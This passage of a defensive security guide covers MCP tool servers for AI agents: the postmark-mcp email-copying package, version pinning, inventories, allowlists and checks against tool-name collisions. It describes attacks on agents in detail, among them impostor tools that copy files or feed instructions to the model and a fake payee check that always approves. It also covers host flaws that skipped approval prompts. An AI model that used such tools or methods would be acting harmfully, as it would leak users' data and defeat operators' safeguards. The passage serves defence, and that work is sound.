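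The first month takes much more work, because reviewing all 180 tools at the same pace would take 25 hours. If staff need only 60 of them, and the mix of risks is the same, the reviews would take a little over 8 hours. Some days will also be much busier than average, because one release can change all 15 tools of a server at once. Reviewers will be most tempted to use an approve-all button on those days.

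The administrator should rank tools by risk, because a server's own annotations may label `delete_all` as harmless. The ranking should depend on whether a tool can send data outside the company, delete or overwrite anything, spend money, or accept free text that could carry a secret. New arguments in a schema belong in the high-risk group for the same reason. Low-risk tools still need a review, but it can be shorter.

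Some calls still need a prompt after these reviews, because reading a tool's definition can't reveal that the agent is about to email the wrong customer. But the company could limit prompts to the few calls that would be hard to undo. If those are 1% of the total, each person sees about ten prompts a month, few enough to notice each one.

An administrator can approve by habit too, and then one careless click affects all 40 people. The approval rate won't show whether this is happening, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything. A colleague can test for it by occasionally adding an obviously wrong but harmless instruction to a tool definition on a test server and seeing whether the reviewer refuses it. For the most dangerous tools, a second approver is worth the delay.

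Slow reviews may also lead staff to connect servers themselves, outside the approval process. Claude's connector permissions, for example, cover only connectors that the organisation has added, not servers that a member runs locally, so an administrator could approve every change in the official list without ever seeing a local server.

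## Keeping an inventory and pinning server versions (September 2025 to 2026)

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, and ran on the user's own machine, as `tracker` does. A developer with the username phanpak had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it under the same name on npm. The early releases did only what was advertised. Release 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

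Koi says its monitoring software flagged the postmark-mcp release because the package's behaviour had changed. A check on tool definitions would have missed the change, because the sending tool has no argument for blind copies in the code reproduced in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. The server added the blind-copy address after the tool was called, so the address was never in the model's input, and a user who confirmed the call would have seen only the intended recipient.

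This tool had been on npm for about two days when it turned malicious, though Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" first. Snyk, another security company, dates release 1.0.0 to 15 September and 1.0.18 to 17 September, and The Hacker News (2025) also dates 1.0.16 to 17 September. The fifteen clean versions came out within those two days, so their number was not evidence of a long track record.

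The number of victims is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% led to active use, and treated each of those as one organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. The Hacker News puts total downloads at 1,643, which roughly fits Koi's weekly figure for a package that was available for about ten days. But automated systems also download packages, and no data supports the 20% figure.

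The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but installed copies kept forwarding mail. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. It advises customers to avoid any package that claims to come from Postmark but doesn't appear in its documentation, a one-minute check that would have ruled this package out.

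When the news broke, an operator needed to know whether anyone in the company ran postmark-mcp and, if so, which release. An inventory records this information. Version pinning keeps a server on one exact, recorded release until the operator chooses to update it, so other releases aren't installed automatically.

### From "latest" to an exact release

Suppose the host starts `tracker` with this configuration entry:

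```json
"tracker": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "tracker-mcp"]
}
```

The program `npx` downloads an npm package and runs it. Because the entry names no version, npm normally supplies the newest one, and writing `tracker-mcp@latest` has the same effect. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, a 2026 white paper by Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found that servers set to `@latest` fetch new package versions every time the agent loads. If the developer of `tracker` published a harmful release at noon, an agent that started at 12:05 would run it without anyone at the company having decided to update.

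The first remedy is to write `tracker-mcp@1.4.2` instead. Chi, in *Pin your MCP server versions*, gives the equivalents for other launchers: `==` and a version number for `uvx`, which runs Python packages, and a SHA-256 digest for Docker images. An exact version leaves some things open, and further layers close most of them:

| Layer | What it holds constant for `tracker` | What can still change |
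|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The release, 1.4.2 | The libraries it depends on |
| Lockfile | The version of every library, including libraries of libraries | The files behind a version number |
| Package hash or container digest | The files themselves | Whatever the server downloads while running |
| Waiting period | Nothing, but it keeps new releases out for a set time | Flaws that nobody reports in that time |

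The gap in the first row is wide. The package file that Snyk printed for postmark-mcp lists five libraries and accepts later releases of each within the same major version. Even if a user had pinned the server to an exact version, npm would still have chosen the versions of all five. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) points out that controlling these indirect dependencies requires a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything installed. Changes of this kind also happen without an attacker, as the reinstalled tools in the ProbeID study showed.

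To use a lockfile for `tracker`, the operator installs the package once in its own folder and keeps the lockfile that npm creates there. On other machines, the command `npm ci` installs exactly what the lockfile lists. The host then starts the installed copy and downloads nothing:

```json
"tracker": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["/opt/mcp/tracker/node_modules/tracker-mcp/index.js"]
}
```

An npm lockfile holds a hash for each downloaded package, and npm stops the installation if a package doesn't match its hash. A container image's digest covers the whole image, including its libraries. A tag such as `tracker:1.4` is weaker than a digest because the publisher can move it to a different image.

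A hash identifies files but doesn't show where they came from. Docker (2025) partly addresses this by tying every server it builds for its catalogue to a specific source commit, so that an operator can find the code behind a release. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* describes a stricter check, in which its ToolHive software accepts a container only if a signed record shows that the expected workflow built it from the official repository. A check that required Postmark's repository would have rejected phanpak's copy, but it would still accept a harmful change to the official repository.

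### How long to wait before updating

A waiting period gives other people time to find a bad release. The postmark-mcp dates allow a rough test of this. The malicious release, 1.0.16, appeared on 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, added the package on 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). An operator with a seven-day rule would have installed the release a day before Koi's report, while a fourteen-day rule would have kept it out.

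One case can't settle how long to wait before installing a new release. Koi's software happened to notice this package, and a subtler change might have gone undetected for months. Waiting also depends on someone else examining new releases, so it protects operators least when a package is obscure. Fourteen days seems a reasonable starting point for a server that handles email or customer data, where a new feature can usually wait.

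The operator should also apply the waiting period to the age of the package itself. Someone who first installed postmark-mcp on 18 September and pinned it would have pinned the malicious release.

### How many configurations are unpinned

*Scanning the Harness* found unpinned MCP packages in 260 setups for AI coding agents, or 24.5% of the 1,063 setups with any MCP configuration. Reviewers had checked the 272 cases the scanner flagged and removed 12, including templates and test material.

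Ishchin, a developer of agent security software, reports in *We scanned 900 MCP configs on GitHub. 75% had security problems* that 43.6% of 900 public configuration files named packages without a version. His summary, "Nobody pins versions", goes well beyond that figure, although the remaining files did not necessarily pin versions, since some may not have launched any package.

The two scans counted different things and handled templates differently, so the gap between their results doesn't show a trend. Both cover only published configurations, which may differ from those inside companies. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset with 9,200 server declarations from projects' host files, would allow a larger count, but it leaves pinning to later research.

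### The cost of pinning

Pinning a version blocks security fixes as well as harmful releases. In July 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a small program that lets hosts that support only local servers connect to remote ones. According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), a malicious remote server could use the flaw to run commands on the machine of a user who connected to it through mcp-remote. An attacker on the local network could do the same if the connection was unencrypted. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it.

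JFrog's sample configuration launches mcp-remote without specifying a version, so a user who had copied it would probably have received the fix the next time mcp-remote started. A user who had pinned version 0.1.15 would have stayed vulnerable until someone changed the entry.

Unpinned packages are still not the safer choice. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the official record of the mcp-remote flaw, listed no known exploitation on the day of disclosure. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get the user to connect to a hostile server or had to intercept an insecure connection. The harmful release of postmark-mcp required neither. Automatic updates deliver fixes and attacks equally quickly, and the operator has no chance to tell them apart. Pinning is worthwhile only if someone keeps track of fixes.

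Known vulnerabilities are common enough that checking for them should be a regular job. The security vendor Straiker says that 4,242 of the more than 17,651 MCP servers it tracks have at least one known vulnerability, 680 of them critical. Security vendors have an incentive to count generously, and a known vulnerability in a library may be unreachable in the server that uses it. Even so, an operator with a dozen servers should expect some of them to need a fix within a year.

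An update routine could work like this:

1. Every day, software compares the packages and libraries in the operator's lockfiles with public lists of vulnerable and malicious releases.
2. If an installed release is malicious, the operator stops the server, replaces its credentials and finds out what data passed through it.
3. If an installed release has a serious flaw, the operator skips the waiting period and aims to install the fix within two working days. Until then, the operator disables the server or the feature concerned.
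4. Other updates wait fourteen days and then go through together, perhaps once a month.
5. Before any update, someone reads the code changes between the old and new releases, runs the new one with test credentials, and compares its tool definitions with the approved ones.
6. The operator changes the version, lockfile and hash on every machine and restarts the hosts. As Li and Gao note, a host has to restart its clients to pick up changes to a server, so an old copy may otherwise keep running.

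For mcp-remote, the operator would have found version 0.1.15 at the first step, on the day the flaw entered the lists. The operator could then have blocked connections to untrusted or unencrypted servers, a mitigation JFrog recommends, while a colleague tested 0.1.16. The operator might also have found that mcp-remote was no longer necessary, because by the time of JFrog's report, Cursor, Windsurf and, for paying users, Claude Desktop could connect to remote servers directly.

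An attacker can call a malicious release an urgent security fix, so the exception in the third step needs a safeguard. The operator should skip the waiting period only when an independent advisory names the fixed version, and never based on the package's release notes.

Reading the changes, as in the fifth step, would have worked well for postmark-mcp. Snyk found only one notable difference between the clean 1.0.15 and the malicious 1.0.18, a couple of lines that included the outside address in plain text.

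### Servers that an operator cannot pin

`mail` runs on the provider's machines, so the operator has no files to pin. Even when an address ends in `/v2`, the provider is at best promising to keep the interface the same. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server users already trust can often change its capabilities or data access without anyone's approval.

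Public listings don't help much with pinning, because the official registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions that clients depend on. Kraishan proposes that the registry keep these versions, require consent to a change of address, and show clients what changed.

Until something like that exists, an operator can limit what an unseen change could do:

- Fingerprints detect changed definitions, though not changed code.
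- The approval for `mail` should cover its exact address. If the provider announces a new one, or the server redirects the client to one, the operator reviews it as a new server.
- A narrow credential limits the damage. If the agent only has to read mail, its credential shouldn't allow sending.
- A contract can require the provider to announce changes and report security incidents. It prevents nothing by itself, but it gives the operator someone to hold responsible.

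The NSA recommends always preferring a local instance of the server for private data. This is possible only if the provider publishes the code, and it makes the operator responsible for updates again. Running the server locally gives the operator control over the code that handles the credential and builds each request, but a local connector to an online mailbox still sends its requests to the provider.

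### What the inventory records

The NSA recommends an inventory of every deployed MCP agent and tool, with versions, patch history and known security concerns. For an operator who has to act on it during an incident, a few more fields are useful. These are sample entries for the example company:

| Field | `tracker` | `mail` |
|---|---|---|
| Source | npm package `tracker-mcp` | `mcp.mail.example` |
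| Publisher check | The vendor's documentation names the package | The provider's documentation names the address |
| Version | 1.4.2, with the lockfile's hash | None; fingerprints of 14 September 2026 |
| Owner | Head of engineering | Office manager |
| Installed on | Six developers' machines | All staff accounts |
| Data reached | Issues, including customer names | All staff email |
| Credentials | One token for one project | One grant per person, to read and send |
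| Last review | 1 September 2026 | 14 September 2026 |

The owner is a person who can say whether the company still needs the server and who will notice when it stops working. Without an owner, a server tends to stay connected because nobody dares to remove it.

An inventory should take each server's version from the lockfile or the package manager, because the version a server reports can be wrong. In the code that Snyk published, the malicious release 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp reported its version to clients as 1.0.0, perhaps only because the developer had never updated that line. An inventory built from reported versions would have listed it as the harmless first release.

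The inventory should record what each credential permits, where the company stores it and how to revoke it, but never the secret itself. The security company Astrix found that 88% of the servers it examined needed credentials. After the postmark-mcp report, Snyk advised users to replace their Postmark tokens and any passwords, keys or reset links that had appeared in the copied emails. An operator can identify what those emails exposed only by knowing what data the server reached.

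Old inventory entries are also useful. If they show that a machine ran release 1.0.12 until 20 September and 1.0.18 after that, the company knows which emails to examine.

Majeed and colleagues note that no vulnerability database exists specifically for MCP servers. General databases cover many of the packages, and OSV, for example, has an entry for postmark-mcp. Software can check the inventory against these databases if it lists each package's exact name and registry. `mail` has no package to match, so the operator depends on the provider's announcements.

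### Finding servers that nobody recorded

Staff can connect a server in a minute, so an inventory based only on requests will miss some. Koi says that such servers appear in no asset inventory and bypass the usual vendor checks. No single search finds them all, because each kind of record covers different servers.

Configuration files are the best place to start an inventory. Searching for them by content is better than searching by name, since even the most common name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of the repositories with such files that Majeed and colleagues examined. Ishchin's scanner looked for two known filenames and for any file with the key `mcpServers`. A company can run the same search on its own machines and code repositories, but it will miss applications that use another key or define their servers in program code.

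Process records show which programs a host has started. They matter most for local servers like `tracker`, which don't open a network port. If Cursor starts `npx` and the package isn't in the inventory, someone has added a server. An occasional check may miss a server that runs for only a few seconds, so continuous monitoring works better than a weekly list.

The NSA recommends regularly scanning the company's own network for servers that lack authentication, run outdated versions or were set up outside approved change control. Because servers may change ports, it suggests comparing each scan with the last. A scan of the local network can't find `notes`, which runs elsewhere, but the company's proxy or domain-name logs will show connections to its address.

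Gateway logs list only the servers whose traffic passes through the gateway. They are most useful here when compared with the other records. If a server appears in a configuration file but never in the gateway logs, it is either idle or bypassing the gateway.

The published scans give more information about risky servers than about unapproved ones. Noma found that a typical enterprise environment has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. Ishchin found that about one in eleven public configuration files gave the agent direct access to command execution. Neither figure shows how many of those tools or servers someone had approved, since a configuration file doesn't contain that information. An operator can measure this internally by comparing search results with the inventory. If the searches find 30 servers and the inventory lists 12 of them, the operator needs to assign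 an owner to each of the other 18 or remove it.

The first search is likely to find useful tools that staff added in good faith. If the company removes them all the same day, staff will hide the next ones more carefully. Letting anyone register a server without blame for a short period would probably make the inventory more complete.

### Enforcing an allowlist

An allowlist is the part of the inventory that software enforces, so that only the listed servers may run or receive traffic. Each entry must identify a server as exactly as an approval does, by its full launch command or full address. Allowing anything started with `npx` would allow every package on npm. The most frequent launch entry in Ishchin's data was `run`, with 136 occurrences. It is a bare wrapper that can execute any command, so a rule that allowed it would not block anything.

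An operator can enforce the list in several places, and each leaves gaps:

- **In the host.** If the host accepts a server list that only administrators can change, it can refuse everything else. This has no effect on other hosts that staff install.
- **At the package source.** The company can run its own copy of npm that offers only approved releases, and block the public one. Remote servers are unaffected.
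- **At the outgoing proxy.** The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that allows only specific addresses and access methods. This blocks unlisted remote servers from every host on the network.
- **At the gateway.** If only the gateway holds the credentials for `mail`, a connection that bypasses it has nothing to log in with.

A proxy rule would not have stopped postmark-mcp. The server added the extra recipient to an ordinary request to Postmark, and Postmark's machines delivered the copy, so all the server's traffic out of the company went to an approved address.

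An agent with a shell can also get around an allowlist by downloading and starting a package itself. *Scanning the Harness* found 67 setups whose settings allowed unrestricted shell commands or broad use of programs that can run other code, including package runners such as `npx`. An operator who maintains a server allowlist should remove such permissions or confine the agent to a machine that can reach only the company's own package source.

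### What the official registry verifies

The official MCP Registry opened in preview in September 2025 and is still in preview. It verifies who controls a name, which is useful, but an allowlist needs much more than that, so being listed there is not enough reason to allow a server.

Each entry has a two-part name that starts with the publisher's namespace. Under the Model Context Protocol project's rules for publishers, someone who logs in with the GitHub account `alice` can publish only under `io.github.alice/`. To use `com.example/`, a publisher must prove control of example.com with a DNS record or a file on the website. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish in its namespace. Ordinary members could too, until the project tightened the rule to stop them from publishing or overwriting servers in the organisation's name.

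The registry also checks the link between an entry and its package. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must contain the same server name as the registry entry, which stops people from listing someone else's package as their own. Publishers can't change a version's entry after publishing it and must submit a new version instead.

These checks would have helped with postmark-mcp only if users had read the namespace. The developer couldn't have published under `com.postmarkapp/`, because that requires control of Postmark's domain. But `io.github.phanpak/postmark-mcp` would have been a valid name, and users could have seen from it that the server came from phanpak, not Postmark. Anyone who installed the package straight from npm would have skipped the registry.

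The registry stores descriptions of servers and doesn't examine their code. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) explains that the registry relies on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub for the security of the packages themselves. For remote servers, no package registry fills this role. A verified name also doesn't show that the publisher is honest or competent, or that nobody has taken over the account. The scope of the project's Security Interest Group includes the wider problem of proving that a server is what its publisher claims.

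The official registry isn't meant to be a company's own list either. Its maintainers expect other registries to build on its data and don't intend it to be read directly by hosts. The NSA suggests using the registry service to enrol servers for internal use. But according to StackOne, a company that sells integrations for agents, the official registry doesn't accept servers on private networks, and its maintainers tell companies to run their own registries. The official code isn't designed for self-hosting, so a company would need other software that follows the same interface. The company could copy the entries it has reviewed into its own registry, each with an exact version or address, and set its hosts to use only that list.

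## Blocking names that collide with privileged tools (2025 and 2026)

An approved server still chooses its own tool names. If the `notes` and `tracker` servers both offer a tool called `search`, a mix-up sends some search text to the wrong company. A mix-up can do much more damage if `notes` offers a tool called `read_file`, which is also the name of one of the agent's privileged tools.

The agent's built-in tools are `run_shell`, `read_file` and `write_file`. Suppose the company has also written three privileged internal tools. `pay_invoice` sends money, `check_payee` must run before any payment, and `notes_purge` lets administrators delete old notes.

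### What an impostor gains

A name collision first puts the call's arguments at risk. A search tool receives a few words, but `write_file` receives a file's full text, `run_shell` may receive a command containing a password, and `pay_invoice` receives a bank account and an amount. If the host sends one of these calls to `notes`, the data will have left the company before anyone notices.

An impostor tool also controls the reply the model receives. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes a fake `read_file` that returns the correct contents while secretly copying the file. This attack needs disk access, so it suits a malicious local server. A remote server would receive only the file's path, but it could return made-up contents that include instructions to the model.

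The second harm is that a permission meant for the real tool applies to the impostor. The best-documented examples come from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can post files to chat apps. GitLab's March advisory, *GHSA-jjgj-cpp9-cvpv* (2026), describes how a malicious MCP server could put a file path in a tool's result and have OpenClaw send that file to a channel such as Discord or Slack. In a code change titled *Security*, the developers limited this privilege to a list of built-in tools, including `exec` and `browser`. They left out plugin and MCP tools on purpose, according to a comment in the code.

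But the list contained only names. The April release notes of OpenClaw (2026) describe a fix for tools that a calling program supplies with its request. If OpenClaw treated such a tool's name as equivalent to a built-in tool's, the tool inherited the right to attach local files. OpenClaw now rejects the request and grants the privilege only to the exact names of the built-in tools registered for that run. This collision is very close to the one `notes` could cause, although the tools arrived by a different route. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of a related advisory, lists the change as an extra layer of defence against a flaw that was mainly elsewhere.

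OpenClaw also had a flaw that didn't require a matching name. Versions before 2026.2.23 could skip the user's approval prompt if a tool's name suggested reading, according to *CVE-2026-32898 Detail* in NVD, the official US record. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32898* (2026) rates this flaw 5.4 out of 10. A more serious flaw, rated 7.5 in GitLab's *GHSA-74wf-h43j-vvmj* (2026), lasted until version 2026.3.22. If a call carried conflicting information about which tool it was for, OpenClaw might run a dangerous tool without asking. A malicious plugin in a shared project could also run code by claiming the ID of one of OpenClaw's own chat channels, according to CraftedSignal, a security news feed.

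People have reported these flaws, but there appears to be no public report of anyone using a colliding privileged name against a real user. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists the exploitation status of the name-based approval flaw as "none" on 23 March 2026. Shen and colleagues kept only threats that someone had demonstrated, but they accepted laboratory demonstrations, so their entry on name spoofing doesn't show that such attacks happen in practice.

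The third harm is the hardest to notice. Before each payment, the agent calls `check_payee` and continues if the answer is "approved". An impostor tool with the same name can defeat this check just by returning "approved" every time. It needs no special permission and causes no error, and the log shows a completed check.

Some software has allowed one tool to replace another, though none of these advisories involves a replaced safety check. GCVE's *GHSA-67Q9-58VJ-32QX* (2026) covers Tencent's WeKnora, which stored each tool under its exposed name. If a second tool arrived with the same name, WeKnora silently discarded the first. The published demonstration replaced another server's web tool and depended on the user adding the malicious service before the legitimate one. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw. The host's own code should run a check as important as `check_payee` before sending any payment,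 so that the model never has to choose the right tool.

### The check at registration

The control is a reserved list, which holds names that no connected server may use. Shen and colleagues recommend reserving popular tool names in public registries. That would help people who browse a registry, but it wouldn't protect a host that connects to a server directly, so the host or gateway needs its own check. It runs the following steps for every tool in every list it receives:

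1. Load the reserved list. It contains every built-in and internal tool with high authority, along with any other names that the host accepts for them.
2. Refuse a tool whose name contains anything other than ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, which are the characters MCP recommends.
3. Reduce the tool's raw name, as the server sent it, to a comparison key that ignores case, separators and common look-alikes. Do the same for its exposed name and for every reserved name.
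4. If either of the tool's keys equals a reserved key, leave the tool out of the model's list. The server's other tools continue to work.
5. Log the refusal.

The second step deals with most look-alike names. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" are different characters, but they look the same in most fonts. Other characters are invisible. According to *The Invisible Payload* (2026), mainstream terminals, chat apps and code editors don't display the ones Rashidi tested, so a `read_file` with them added would look exactly like the real one.

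A few look-alikes remain within ASCII, such as the digit 1 and the letter l. A short function can handle these along with case and separators:

```python
FOLD = str.maketrans({"0": "o", "1": "l", "i": "l",
                      "_": None, "-": None, ".": None, "/": None})

def comparison_key(name):
    return name.lower().translate(FOLD)
```

The function turns `read_file`, `Read-File`, `readFile` and `read_fi1e` into the same key, `readflle`. It also changes i to l because a capital I looks like a lowercase l. The key is only for comparison, and the host should never show it to the model or use it to send a call.

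Suppose `notes` offers five new tools, and the host joins server IDs and tool names with a double underscore:

| Name from `notes` | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Refused | The name is on the reserved list |
| `Run-Shell` | Refused | It has the same key as `run_shell` |
| `pay_invoice`, with a Cyrillic "а" | Refused | It contains a forbidden character |
| `purge` | Refused | The exposed name, `notes__purge`, has the same key as `notes_purge` |
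| `execute_command` | Sent to quarantine | Neither key matches a reserved one |

The fourth case is the reason to compare both names. `purge` is harmless by itself, and the provider couldn't have known about the company's internal tool, but a model choosing between `notes__purge` and `notes_purge` could easily pick the wrong one. Comparing only exposed names would also miss collisions, because `notes__read_file` doesn't match `read_file`.

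The fifth case, `execute_command`, shows the limit of comparing spelling. The name sounds like a synonym for `run_shell`, and the model might choose it for the same tasks. The operator can reserve common synonyms such as `bash` and `exec`, but an attacker can always find another. Shen and colleagues describe a malicious `generate_support_incident` that competes with a legitimate `create_support_ticket`, and no sensible spelling comparison would match those two. Whoever reviews quarantined tools has to catch such names.

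The log entry should contain the server ID, the raw name, the exposed name and the reserved name that matched. It should show unusual characters as Unicode code points, because otherwise the refused name may look like an ordinary `pay_invoice` to the person reading the log. An exact match on `read_file` is usually accidental and can wait for the next review. A Cyrillic letter in an otherwise English name is much harder to explain as an accident, so it justifies an immediate alert and probably disconnecting the server.

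The check also has to cover the final set of tools. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that could add tools from bundled MCP servers after the operator's tool policy had been applied, so the policy did not cover them. The operator should also rerun the check after updating the host, because a new release may add a built-in tool whose name a connected server already uses.

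### Two supporting rules

The first supporting rule is that nothing can overwrite a built-in tool. The host registers its own tools before it connects to any server, then rejects any attempt to replace them. This protects the built-in `read_file` even if someone forgot to add it to the reserved list.

Under the second rule, each permission belongs to a pair, the server ID and the tool name. Built-in tools have a reserved ID, such as `builtin`, that no connected server may use, so a permission for (`builtin`, `read_file`) doesn't apply to (`notes`, `read_file`). According to Anthropic, Claude Code similarly reserves the server name `workspace` for internal use, and if a user's configuration defines a server with that name, Claude Code skips the server and shows the user a warning to rename it.

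*MCP Tool Collision*, a short guide from the security training company SecDim, recommends a stricter version in which software identifies tools by something that never changes, such as a hash of the server's manifest. But a hash is a poor identifier because it changes with every update, while the pair stays the same.

Several products already support rules based on pairs of server and tool name. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* documents conditions on both the service and the tool name, though administrators can set them only from the command line. Docker's gateway treats its own built-in tools as a separate class, so rules for them don't depend on a server's name. Docker's *MCP access policies* warns that a rule for a server must match every name the server is registered under. If a company registered the same service as both `notes` and `team-notes`,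 blocking a tool under one name would leave it available under the other. Operators should therefore give each server only one ID.

The pair of server ID and tool name must also determine where a call goes. According to a code comment in *zeph-mcp 0.18.2*, a library for MCP connections published on docs.rs, the software routes calls by a simplified name. If two tools share that name, one silently hides the other, whatever their trust levels. The docs.rs page for *zeph-mcp 0.19.3* documents a full name, made of the server ID and the tool name, that the library uses for logging and quarantine. An operator would still need to check which name the library uses to route calls.

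### Do correct prefixes make the list unnecessary?

With correct prefixes, the `read_file` tool from the `notes` server becomes `notes__read_file`, so the host can't confuse it with the built-in `read_file`. If the host also assigns permissions to each pair of server and tool, the `notes` tool doesn't get the built-in tool's permissions. An operator could reasonably ask what a list of reserved names adds, especially since it will block some legitimate tools.

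This argument holds as long as every rule names a server. Google's *Policy engine*, the documentation for permission rules in Gemini CLI, describes a wildcard that matches one tool name on all servers. Suppose the operator connects a trusted file server, `files`, and writes a rule that lets the agent use `mcp_*_read_file` without confirmation. When `notes` later adds its own `read_file`, the exposed name `mcp_notes_read_file` matches the rule, so the agent can use the wrong tool without confirmation even though every prefix is correct. Google recommends naming the server in a separate field, which would prevent this, and a reserved list protects operators who haven't done so.

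Rules that block tools by pattern have the opposite weakness. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies* gives the example of `.*delete.*`, which blocks tools such as `delete_table` and `user_delete`. That pattern wouldn't block a tool called `tidy_up` that deletes the same data.

Prefixes also don't help users who can't see them. If an interface shows only the server's own tool names, as Zed's once did, a user asked to confirm `read_file` will probably assume it is the built-in tool. Claude Code labels each MCP call with the server's name, which mostly solves the problem for users who look at the label.

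The last difficulty is that the model may leave out the prefix and call plain `read_file`. Models do call tools that don't exist. OpenClaw's April release notes describe runs in which the model kept calling a tool that the operator had removed, until the run timed out. A strict host returns an error for an unknown name, but a more lenient one guesses which tool was meant and can wrongly pick either a built-in tool or a server's tool. docs.rs' *koda-core 0.2.4*, the code of another agent, contains a table that maps variants such as `list_files` to the built-in tool `List`. In a host with such a table, a call meant for `notes__list_files` but missing its prefix would return a list of local files. If a host instead searched its servers for any tool name with the right ending, a call meant for a disabled built-in tool could go to `notes`.

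koda-core's developers left ambiguous names such as `search` out of the table, because they preferred an error to a silent mistake. That is the right choice for privileged tools too. If a host does accept alternative names for its built-in tools, each of them belongs on the reserved list.

Adding prefixes to tool names can weaken an existing safeguard. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* reports that when Codex CLI introduced prefixes, a reviewer worried that prefixed MCP tools might get past a guard that limited certain operations to a built-in JavaScript tool. The article doesn't say whether this was possible in practice. Operators should retest the rules that protect built-in tools after any change to the naming format.

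The objection is right about a well-designed host with strict rules and a clear interface. There, the list mainly keeps the model and the user from getting confused, which is still useful. But a reserved list takes little effort, and few operators can verify all of those conditions for every host their staff use.

### Refusing or renaming

The main drawback is that legitimate servers use the same names. `read_file`, for example, is the obvious name for a tool that reads files. If the company connects the `files` server to give the agent access to a shared drive, the check will block its `read_file` and `write_file` tools, which may be the only ones the staff wanted.

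The alternative to blocking the tool is to rename it. The host could show the model `files__open_shared_document` and still send the server a call for `read_file`, using the same table that handles prefixes. The agent keeps the function, and the model sees two clearly different names.

Automatic renaming would undo much of the protection. If the host renamed a second `read_file` to `read_file_2`, the model would still see the tool, with a name that looks like a newer version of the real one. Renaming would also leave the server's descriptions unchanged, so a malicious server could still claim that its tool replaces the built-in one. Even an honest server's descriptions may still refer to `read_file`, which would now point the model to the built-in tool instead of the server's own.

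Some other software rejects colliding names. TanStack's *DuplicateToolNameError* documents an error in a library for building AI applications. When an ordinary function has the same name as a model provider's own `web_search` tool, the library raises the error and stops before sending the request. Claude Code similarly refuses the name `workspace` and leaves a person to choose another.

An operator can set the host to refuse, by default, any tool whose name matches that of a privileged tool. An administrator who wants the tool reviews its definition, chooses a distinct name and records an exception for that server and tool. The exception should lapse if the definition changes. Otherwise, a tool called `files` needs only one review, which takes a few minutes. Administrators should not be able to make exceptions for names with look-alike characters, and there is rarely a good reason for an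 outside server to offer a tool called `run_shell` or `pay_invoice`.

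## The controls in combination and the evidence of 2026

Each control depends on another's output. A gateway can't look up an approval without a fingerprint, and it can't find the right fingerprint until it has identified the tool's server. The checks therefore have a natural order, from the whole server to a single call.

### The order of checks

| Check | What the gateway compares | What it passes on | If the check fails |
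|---|---|---|---|
| Known server | The full launch command or address, with the allowlist | The server ID | Block the server |
| Expected version | The package hash or container digest, with the inventory | The release, or a note that there is none to check | Block a local server, warn about a remote one |
| Permitted name | The raw and exposed names, with the reserved list and the names in use | The pair of server ID and tool name | Leave out the tool |
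| Matching fingerprint | The definition, with the baseline | The definition, marked as unchanged, changed or new | Alert the operator and withhold the tool |
| Valid approval | The fingerprint and the user, with the approval records | The definition, to the model | Withhold the tool |
| The call | The tool's current state, the user and the arguments | The request, to the server | Block it, or ask the user |

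The server and version checks must run before a local server starts, because starting it runs its code. A gateway can run these checks for `tracker` only if the gateway, not the host, launches the program. The name, fingerprint and approval checks run each time a server sends a tool list. The last check runs on every call, since an administrator may have refused a tool after the model received the tool list.

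The name check comes before approval so that a tired reviewer cannot accept a tool that fails it. If `notes` offers a tool called `write_file`, the gateway leaves it out before review.

A check should block when its failure means that nobody has accepted what is about to run or reach the model. It should only warn when it lacks the information to decide. `mail` has no package to compare, and refusing it for that reason would rule out every remote server. A change in the version number that `mail` reports for itself should only be logged.

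*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends tool permissions that deny by default. That is the right end state, but if an operator turns on every check at once, the agents will have no tools because the baseline is empty. The fingerprint and approval checks can start in a warning mode while someone reviews the existing tools. They protect nothing in that mode, so this period should be short. The allowlist and the reserved list need no baseline and can block from the first day.

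### Six events at the example company

Suppose that all of these happen in one week:

1. A developer tries to connect `diagrams`, a server that nobody has registered, through the gateway.
2. The publisher of `tracker` releases version 1.4.3, and one laptop installs it.
3. `mail` adds a sentence to the description of `search_messages`.
4. `notes` adds a tool called `share_note`.
5. `notes` adds a tool called `write_file`.
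6. The provider of `notes` changes its code to send a copy of every search to another company, and leaves all the definitions as they were.

| Event | Server | Version | Name | Fingerprint | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown server | Blocks | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Package update | Passes | Blocks | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Reworded description | Passes | Nothing to check | Passes | Withholds and alerts | No approval for the new text |
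| New tool | Passes | Nothing to check | Passes | Alerts, no baseline entry | Withholds |
| Reserved name | Passes | Nothing to check | Refuses | Not reached | Not reached |
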